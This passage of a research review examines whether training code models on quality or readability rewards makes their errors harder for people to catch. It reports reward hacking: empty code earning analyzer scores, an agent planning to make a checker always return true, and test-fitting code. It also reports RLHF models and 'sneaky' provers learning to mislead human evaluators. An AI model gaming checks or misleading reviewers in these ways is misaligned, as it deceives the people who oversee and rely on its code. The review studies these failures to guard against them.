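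In another example, the function multiplies a list of numbers and returns the word "Overflow" if the product is over a million. The quality-trained model's version is better presented, with comments, a named limit and type annotations, which state the kinds of value that go in and come out. But the annotations give the output as a whole number, which is wrong when the function returns "Overflow". For the list 1,000, 2,000, 0, the quality-trained version also returns "Overflow" after the second number, while the other version continues to the zero and returns 0. The right answer depends on the problem statement, which the paper doesn't print. Robeyns and Aitchison warn that the paired examples may behave differently and may contain bugs, but a person choosing quickly could pick the better-looking version without noticing either problem.

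### Rewarding quality without correctness

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports early experiments with security tasks in which the reward left out correctness. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, which got full marks because an analyzer can't find a fault in an empty program.

REAL is a training method that averages a quality reward and a correctness reward. In its maintainability experiments, the quality reward is 1 if the static analyzer MyPy finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. MyPy mainly checks type annotations and whether the code matches them, which is only a small part of what makes code maintainable. The correctness reward is the share of tests passed, and code that doesn't run gets a penalty of −1.

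Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model and tested them on 519 programming problems. These are the results for the smallest and largest:

| Model size | Reward used in training | Passed all tests (%) | Passed MyPy (%) | Passed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| | Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| | Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
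| | Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| | Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| | Both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

When quality was the only reward, the smallest model satisfied MyPy almost every time but solved almost none of the problems. The largest model lost only 2.5 percentage points of correctness, and the middle one (3 billion parameters) lost 3.3. In this experiment only the smallest model collapsed into degenerate code, although Kadam concludes that quality-only rewards lead to such a collapse. Perhaps the larger models could earn the reward by adding annotations to code they could already write.

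Adding the correctness term fixed the problem at every model size. Models trained on both rewards passed more tests than they had before training, and the smallest model also passed more than a copy of it trained on tests alone. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt had much less effect than training. It raised the largest model's MyPy pass rate from 16 to 23 percent, compared with 92 percent after training on both rewards. However, Yao and colleagues used MyPy for both the code-quality reward and the final grade, and did not have people assess the code.

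The two rewards also improved at different speeds. In an example from a database task, the smallest model's code was insecure and wrong at the start of training. Later it was secure but still wrong, because it joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or". The model corrected the logic only near the end of training. If a developer had stopped training when the quality score leveled off, the code would have passed the security check but still contained a logic error much like the one in `total_sales`.

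A correctness reward protects only what the tests cover, and a model can learn to write code just to pass the tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an AI agent planned to make a checking function always return "true". On a benchmark for detecting code written to fit particular test cases, GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of tasks. Such code can pass every test and still mislead a reader who takes it for a general solution.

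### Do the gains show up on other measures?

Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any kind of quality other than the one they targeted. In the study that produced CodeUltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the same LLM judge labeled the training data and graded the results. LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, and Kadam found no code study that used a judge as the reward and controlled for this bias. In training for general-purpose chatbots, rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from human feedback.

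Some of the evidence on gaming comes from analyzer loops, which optimize the code without training the model. An analyzer flags problems, the model revises the code, and the cycle repeats until no problems are flagged or the budget runs out. Kadam describes several ways this goes wrong. In a user study of a tool called CORE, human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had passed the analyzer CodeQL. In another case, effectively empty output scored 100 percent on a common maintainability index.

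Reviewers can notice failures like these, but others are harder to see. In one study of models that repeatedly revised their own code, adding a static-analysis check raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5 to 20.8 percent, because the check's rules did not detect the removal of defensive code. A reader could easily miss this too, since the revised code doesn't show where a safeguard used to be.

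Loops can also improve code when they include tests. Blyth and colleagues, whose work Kadam reviews, kept a GPT-4o revision only if it did not lower a combined score that ruled out any test failure. Over ten rounds, the share of programs the analyzer flagged as insecure fell from 45 to 13 percent, and the share passing the tests rose from 37 to 47 percent.

Because these studies used different models and tasks, Kadam ran ten techniques on four models with equal limits on the number of calls to each model. In one technique, best-of-n selection, the model writes four programs, and a ranker keeps the one with the fewest weighted analyzer findings among those that pass the public tests. In another, the analyzer loop, the model uses up to four calls to write one program and revise it. Kadam also trained two of the models by reinforcement learning on tests and analyzer findings, then applied the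 same best-of-four selection to their output.

The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. The issue counts come from SonarQube, which imports reports from the same analyzers that the techniques use. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was not used in the training or selection. HumanEval+ is a set of standard exercises that the model may have seen during training, while the contests took place after it was trained.

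| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ solved (%) | New contest problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0 | 29.1 |
| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 86.1 | 28.5 |
| Reinforcement learning and best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3 | 28.1 |

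The loop produced the biggest drop in issues. Kadam reports that on every model, the judge rated the loop's code lower than code chosen by best-of-four selection. Compared with a single attempt, the loop's code got higher ratings on three of the four models, but the improvement was small despite the large drop in issues.

On Gemma 4 31B, selection removed about 7 issues per 1,000 lines and raised the judge's rating by 0.74. The loop removed about 16 but raised the rating by only 0.20. This may be because, among programs a model writes anyway, those with fewer issues tend to be better in other ways too, so selection also favors those other qualities. A model that sees a list of findings can fix each one and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Kadam did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the clarity and hiding example, in which selecting on a score helped readers and training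 on the same score did not.

Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the issues that remained after best-of-four selection. On Gemma 4 31B, the training barely changed the judge's rating or Cognitive Complexity. On the other Gemma model, the judge's rating, an independent measure, rose by 0.17 points, more than the margin of error.

Kadam also rated 440 of the programs for readability and maintainability, and a colleague rated 383 of them. Neither knew which technique or model had produced the code. Kadam's ratings had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues, so programs with fewer issues generally got higher ratings. But the loop's code, which had about half as many issues as the best-of-four code, was rated 0.14 points lower on average, and the code from reinforcement learning was rated 0.07 points higher. Both differences are well within the margin of error of about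 0.26. An issue count can thus closely match people's opinions across a varied sample, yet stop predicting them when a technique targets the count directly. The raters judged how the code looked and were not tested on what it did.

The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests, yet Gemma 4 31B solved 10 percentage points fewer HumanEval+ exercises with the loop than in a single attempt, and 8 points fewer with reinforcement learning. This may be because the model had already seen those exercises, or because a score of 96 percent has little room to rise. On the new contests, no technique differed from a single attempt by more than the margin of error, though Kadam can't rule out losses of less than about six points.

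As the number of candidates in best-of-n selection grew, both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ exercises, even though the number of issues kept falling. Stronger selection on an imperfect score would be expected to have this effect.

With a single call, asking for good-quality code in the prompt increased the number of issues on all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. Ye and colleagues had found that style instructions raised Claude 4.6's readability scores, so similar requests can improve one quality score and worsen another.

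These results extend beyond Kadam's choice of ten techniques. In a second comparison, Kadam used Gemma 4 31B to test 66 published techniques for improving readability, speed or security. Only one beat best-of-n selection on its main target by more than the margin of error, no more than chance would produce, and 22 did worse.

The choice of model matters about as much as any of these techniques. Across 13 current models, the share of contest problems solved correlated at −0.96 with issues per 1,000 lines and at 0.90 with the judge's rating. More capable models write cleaner code by default. The correlation doesn't show why, and their makers may have trained them on quality scores.

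Kadam's study also has limitations. The maintainability measures include programs that failed their tests, so a technique could score better by producing short, broken code. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, although a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave broadly similar results. The people who rated the code all work at Kadam's company.

### Aiming at readability more directly

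Analyzer rewards mostly count broken rules, but two projects from 2026 target readability directly. One, *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, describes a way to steer a model without retraining it. The researchers give the model contrasting examples, such as code with and without good names, and record how its internal activity differs between them. They turn the main direction of this difference into a steering vector, a list of numbers they add to the model's internal activity as it writes.

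The researchers make separate vectors for comments, names and branching, and keep them at right angles so that strengthening one interferes less with the others. A developer can then adjust each vector for different readers, for example by adding comments for beginners. Earlier work they cite found that the benefit of steering grows in proportion to its strength, while the damage to the model's other abilities grows with the square of its strength, so gentle steering does relatively little damage for the benefit it gives.

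The comment vector makes comments more frequent but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also measure success largely by the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about readable code. They justify this with a pilot experiment in which better answers correlated with a stronger tendency to write such code. The answers show whether the model can recognize comments, conventional names and simple branching, but they don't show whether a person understands the code it writes.

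Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, take a different approach and learn the score from programmers' own changes to code. They trained reward models of up to 32 billion parameters to score code on five criteria, including readability and maintainability. The training data contain more than 350,000 pairs, many of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a programmer changed a file to improve its style, the new version counts as the better one. Several language models filtered out changes with mixed or unclear purposes. Training then adjusts the scores so that the better version is likely to win under this formula:

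```text
P(new version is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(new score − old score)))
```

A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88 percent. These labels come from programmers working on real projects, which is an advantage over students' ratings of short fragments. But they record only what a programmer considered an improvement, and nobody tested whether readers understood the new version better.

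The largest Themis model picked the better version in 87.6 percent of 1,499 readability pairs, compared with 75.5 percent for the best existing reward model. More than 90 percent of those pairs came from the same kind of filtering as the training data, though from different projects and later dates. The result therefore shows that the model can predict which version this filtering will label as better.

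Learned readability scores also seem to carry some information about whether code works, unlike a formula based on line counts and character variety. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on readability pairs chose the correct program in 77 percent of the correctness pairs, although general preference data may have contributed. Training on all five criteria raised its accuracy on readability from 71 to 86 percent.

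Paul and colleagues also tested whether tricks designed to fool a judge would fool their models. The largest model still preferred correct code to incorrect code in 81 to 83 percent of pairs, while the smallest did little better than chance. They did not test tricks that make code look clearer than it is. They present the models as a suitable reward for training but did not use them to train a code-writing model. Anyone who trains one this way will need a separate way to check the results, and Kadam lists keeping the training and evaluation signals independent as an open problem for quality rewards.

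## Has training on a stand-in for human judgment made code harder to check?

Training on a stand-in for human judgment made code harder to check in one experiment. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward that imitated the way people check programs. Afterward, people approved many more of its wrong programs, although the model had hardly improved at programming. In a second experiment, on school mathematics, a different kind of training made the model more accurate and kept its solutions easy to check. Neither experiment used a readability score, but both tested whether people could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, which the experiments with code-quality rewards did not.

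### Two easy tests as the reward

The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates people's ratings. Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Each challenge has about 34 tests on average, and they counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its challenge.

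The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, using simple inputs. The researchers therefore set the reward at 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its challenge and 0 if it didn't. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the original model could pass. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts matched another's.

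Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

After the model's training, the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. On challenges that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate of false approvals rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

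Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs. With so few evaluators, the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on all the tests and had people evaluate it on 160 of the 250 challenges. This version wrote more correct programs, and false approvals rose much less. The evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. So the harm seems to have come mainly from the difference between passing two easy tests and being correct, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

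### How the wrong programs got through

Evaluators usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model never saw the evaluators' tests during training, but they resembled the simple tests it had learned to pass.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One challenge was about giving change to people in line for movie tickets. The original model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were any, and an evaluator quickly spotted this. The trained model's program included that check, and although it was also wrong, it passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

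Finally, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which are small functions that each handle part of the job, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. In one example, the original model's program passed 58 percent of the full set of tests, and its clear structure let an evaluator see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed 33 percent. The evaluator struggled to follow its tangled branches, wrote three tests instead, and was misled when the program passed all three.

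Wen and colleagues conclude that people who couldn't follow the code's logic had to rely on tests, which made them easier to mislead. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in false approvals came from poorer readability. A model trained to pass simple tests would probably get more wrong programs past people who write simple tests, even if its code were clear. Nobody collected readability ratings either, so the evidence that the code was less readable comes from structural counts and the researchers' own reading. In Muñoz Barón and colleagues' pooled data, a similar measure of complexity barely predicted correct answers.

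### Would a readability score have helped?

The model had no incentive to write readable code, because its reward depended only on the two tests. A developer could reasonably conclude that the reward should have included a readability score, which might have prevented some of the false approvals. If the score had favored helper functions and simple branching, evaluators might have found more errors by reading the code, as they did with the original model's programs.

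But a readability score might also have made the problem harder to notice. Suppose the developer kept the two-test reward and added a score for clear names and plenty of comments. The model could get the maximum reward for a program like `total_sales` if the two tests missed its error. Evaluators would see tidy code that passes simple tests, with a comment that the loop includes the last day. The tangled programs in the experiment led people to spend more time and write more tests. They might not make that extra effort for a wrong program that seems easy to follow.

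Nobody has tested either possibility. Researchers could do so directly by training one copy of the model on the two tests alone and another on the two tests plus a readability score, then comparing false approvals.

### Flaws in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the misleading behavior. Their strongest evidence concerns the other half of the original study, in which a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In that task, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by more than 20 percentage points.

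The training software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't identify correct answers. That left arguing more persuasively as the main way to raise the reward.

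Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two versions of this experiment. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50 percent. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the answer format as well as on the missing text.

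The rerun shows that the corrected training makes the model more accurate. It didn't include human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors are easier or harder for people to catch.

The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The software cut short roughly 30 to 35 percent of the prompts, so the model sometimes had to solve a challenge without seeing all of it. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Helper functions and descriptive names use up tokens, and a program cut off at the limit will usually fail its tests. The limit itself might have taught the model to write dense code.

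Chandna and colleagues checked that the starting model solved about as many challenges as the original study reported, and measured how many prompts were too long, but they did not rerun the programming training or any of the human tests. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in the programming task. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

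The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because a reward model without the story stands in for people who don't have time to check a long document. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to truncate it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree. Their critics object that the paper presented the setup as standard practice and never mentioned these choices.

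This criticism weakens the programming result less than the story result. The programming reward came from running each program on real tests, so it always contained some information about correctness. The version trained on all the tests probably had the same length limits, and if so, those limits alone can't explain why false approvals rose so much more under the two-test reward. The readability finding is less certain, because the token limit is a simple explanation for dense code and the study doesn't report how readable the other version's programs were.

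Evidence from outside programming also suggests that RLHF can make a model more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF, measuring four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four became more common after RLHF, and the share of responses that evaluators rated perfect rose to more than 80 percent.

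### Training against a "sneaky" opponent

Training can also make a model's work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They use "legibility" to mean how easy a solution is to check, and they measured it by whether people could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it is closer to comprehension than to readability.

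The large model is called the prover and the small one the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Then the prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

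The incorrect solutions then became part of the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again. Both models started over each round, and only the collected solutions carried over.

This example of the reward uses invented scores for four solutions to the same problem. The average score is 0.5. A solution that scores above average earns the difference between its score and the average if it suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. A solution that scores at or below average gets −1.

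| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct and convincing | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under this scheme, the wrong but very convincing solution earns the helpful prover the lowest reward. It would earn the highest if the reward were just the verifier's score.

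Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge the solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They discarded the answers of four people who did no better than chance, which left nearly 16,000 judgments.

For comparison, OpenAI also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less heavily optimized ones.

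In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. The starting model's solutions were already easy to check because it had trained on math written by people.

As a side effect, the sneaky role's errors became subtler over the rounds, and people caught fewer of them. This comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. But it suggests that the same training can also produce a model that is good at misleading people when asked to.

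The verifier also had to be the right size. When it was only a tenth as large as the one in the main experiment, the prover's solutions degenerated. One opened with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and then answered a question about someone's age with 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either result. They suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a verifier much like the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict.

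### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026) report 60 percent compared with 80 percent in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, and OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement in performance. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in performance a legibility tax.

The prover worked out its answer in the same text it used to explain it, so pressure to keep the explanation simple may have limited its reasoning and caused some of the loss in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution for readers.

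Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model then more than two years old. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work, keeping its answer but making it more convincing to a small verifier. When the solver's answer was wrong, they penalized especially convincing rewrites, which discouraged the translator from disguising errors. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

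| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The ordinary game did unusually badly here, perhaps partly because the prover could not reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. The rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. The experiment therefore shows only that a translator can satisfy a small verifier while almost never changing the answers.

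Applying this method to code would be harder. A math solution has one final answer, which a computer can compare before and after the rewrite. A rewritten program must behave like the original on every input, and tests cover only some of them. A translator could turn a correct but dense function into something like `total_sales`, and weak tests would not detect the change in behavior.

### Follow-ups on code

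*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the closest follow-up on code, tested whether an AI prover could help a weaker AI verifier find bugs. For each APPS challenge in the study, a language model inserted a subtle bug into one of two human-written solutions. The typical bug changed only seven characters, about as small a change as fixing `total_sales` takes. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether the program was correct.

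The best methods let the verifier question one or two provers and raised its accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained to work alone. But an improved training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so weak training had probably exaggerated the benefit of questioning provers. The experiment had no human readers. Its programs were also fixed in advance, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn to write code that is easier to check.

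Another approach is to learn from how well people can repair the code. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) looks for ways to divide an AI-written solution into parts that help people repair it. The researchers recorded people repairing solutions divided in different ways and measured how well the code passed its tests as the repairs went on. They then trained models on pairs of divisions in which one had led to better repairs than the other. A division can't do well on this measure just by looking helpful, because people have to use it to fix the program.

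On its alignment blog, OpenAI warns against using the same AI checker to train its coding model, Codex, and to review code after release. A checker used in training can be oversensitive and can have extra information about the task, while one that reviews real code needs to be reliable enough for users to trust and often has incomplete instructions. A model trained too heavily against a shared checker might also learn habits that make later reviews worse, such as an overly cautious or stylized way of writing.

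None of this work trained a model to write code in a prover-verifier game and then tested whether people could find the errors in that code. Kirchner and colleagues named coding as one of the next areas to try.

### Why did the results differ?

The two original studies cover five kinds of training, and their results suggest what protects human checking.

| Task | What earned the reward | Did the checker learn during training? | Effect on human checking |
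|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Passing the two simplest tests | No | Errors rose from 31 to 46 percent |
| Code | Passing all the tests | No | A much smaller rise in false approvals |
| Math | Getting the right answer | No checker | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Math | Convincing the verifier | Yes | No significant change |
| Math | Being correct and convincing, with a sneaky opponent | Yes | Fewer errors in later rounds, ending level with the starting model |

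Rewarding correctness preserved people's ability to check the output in the code experiment but not in the math one. This may be because the math reward depended only on the final answer, so the explanation could become muddled without penalty. In the code experiment, the tests ran the same code that people read, and the evaluators could run it too. They also had ten minutes, while the math evaluators had 45 seconds.

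Retraining the checker may not be enough either. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study as the finding about sneaky errors, so it can't rule out a benefit.

The sneaky opponent may have helped because its wrong solutions came to look like the helpful prover's correct ones. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell the two roles apart almost perfectly from superficial features. By the last round, it could do little better than guess, so a verifier had to evaluate the reasoning to score well. In a variant with a different reward, the two roles kept distinct styles, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

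These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, because the studies differ in their tasks, models, time limits and readers. But they suggest a weakness in using a readability model as a reward, because the people whose ratings trained it never had to choose between two equally tidy versions of a function when only one worked.

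## How much do reviewers understand of the code they approve?

Programmers miss many errors in short pieces of code that they didn't write. In one 2026 experiment, they found about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in unfamiliar methods. In another, they rejected only about half of the incorrect checks that a language model had written for working functions. The results differ on whether people know how well they have understood the code. Neither experiment used a model trained on a readability score, so the results describe how people cope with ordinary AI-written code.

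### What review depended on before AI

Understanding the code was already the hard part of review when people wrote all of it. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review code and then interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code. Yet only a small share of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small, low-level logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that every review depends on understanding the change and its context, and many of the people they interviewed called this their main difficulty. One complained that some reviewers point out formatting mistakes because they are easy to find, even when the code has real mistakes. Such a reviewer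 would make few comments on a neatly formatted function such as `total_sales`.

Reviewers also depended on the author's explanations. Earlier research at Microsoft, which Bacchelli and Bird cite, found that review discussions consisted mainly of explanations of why the author had designed the code a certain way. Someone who submits AI-written code may not be able to explain its design.

The Microsoft study recorded what reviewers did and said, but didn't test how much they understood. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later research that describes review as mentally demanding and limited by attention. How well reviewers detect defects depends on the size of a change, how widely it is scattered across files, and how a tool presents it.

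### Finding errors in familiar and unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understand code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a chatbot, and code they have never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each person solved one task alone, solved another with a chatbot running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and all solutions had to pass a set of tests.

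The participants didn't know that they would later be tested on their understanding. The experimenter put four errors into each program the participant had produced and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Many resembled the error in `total_sales`, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition, or a minus in place of a plus. Participants then had to find the errors by reading the code alongside the task description.

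| Code | Errors found (%) | Average time spent | Markings that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5 | 2 min 3 s | 2.4 |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0 | 2 min 33 s | 3.4 |
| Never seen before | 66.9 | 4 min 8 s | 12.7 |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants needed 33 seconds per error in their own code, 42 seconds in the chatbot-assisted code and 87 seconds in the unseen code. All three differences were statistically significant, although the difference between participants' own code and the chatbot-assisted code was only barely significant (p = 0.043).

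The unseen code is the closest to what a reviewer faces, and a language model had written two of the three ready-made solutions. Participants knew that the code contained errors and had only one short method to search, but they missed a third of the errors. Reviewers usually don't know whether the code has any errors, which probably makes them more likely to miss one. But unlike the participants, they can run the code and question its author.

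Memory explains part of the advantage of writing the code oneself. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the chatbot-assisted code. Someone who remembers typing `<=` will notice a `<` without thinking about what the loop does. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have measured recall as well as comprehension.

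The chatbot cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, while the search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. The more serious drawback was that missed errors rose from 11.5 to 20 percent. Participants didn't use the saved time for extra checking. Screen recordings show that about the same number of people ran the tests in each condition, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

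In an unplanned analysis, participants took longer to find each error if they had kept more of the chatbot's lines or copied more of the task description into their prompts.

Other experiments agree in part. Oertel and colleagues describe one by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterward, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, which had 54 participants, students who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Two smaller experiments found no clear effect on average, though samples this small could easily miss a moderate one. In the first, 15 people working on an existing program performed better with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but didn't understand the program any better.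 In the second, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, though those who let the AI lead struggled with the comprehension tasks.

Unlike a typical reviewer, the people in these experiments had produced the code. But the person who produces code with AI often reviews it too. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who started the AI agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written changes on GitHub. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent.

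### Deciding whether anything is wrong

Reviewers must first notice that there is an error. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers can do this with assertions, which are lines of code that state something that should be true and raise an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that developers check short AI-written assertions about what a program should do, so they have less code to read. This works only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

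The 86 participants all knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each participant saw ten functions, along with an English description of each function and an assertion about its result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was. About half of the assertions were incorrect, meaning each would reject at least one correct result.

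One function takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This is a simplified version of the incorrect assertion about it:

```python
assert result == sorted(x for x in a if x in b)
```

Suppose `a` contains 1, 1 and 2, and `b` contains 1 and 4. The function correctly returns a single 1, but the right-hand side of the assertion keeps both copies of 1 from `a`, so the assertion rejects a correct answer. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw the original version of this assertion recognized that it was incorrect. Among participants who saw a correct assertion about the same function, 92 percent accepted it.

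Across all the functions, participants recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. At these rates, if half of a set of assertions were correct, only about 59 percent of the ones reviewers approved would be correct. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

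The participants didn't approve everything. For a function called `match_parens`, 82 percent spotted the incorrect assertion, but only 18 percent accepted the correct one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the overall pattern may arise because people are biased toward accepting AI output, or because it is harder to establish that a statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no human-written assertions for comparison.

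Participants also spent less time on incorrect assertions they accepted (97 seconds on average) than on those they caught (123 seconds). For correct assertions, the time hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

A follow-up with ten other programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, suggests why. When they judged an assertion incorrect, they often worked through a counterexample, but in 14 of 18 such cases they did so to confirm a judgment they had already made. If reviewers work the same way, they are less likely to do the check that would expose an error if the code doesn't make them suspicious. The programmers relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those were wrong.

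The main experiment also tested the effect of comments. Each participant judged some assertions without a comment and others with a comment that was exact, too strong, incomplete, or both too strong and incomplete. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy over no comment.

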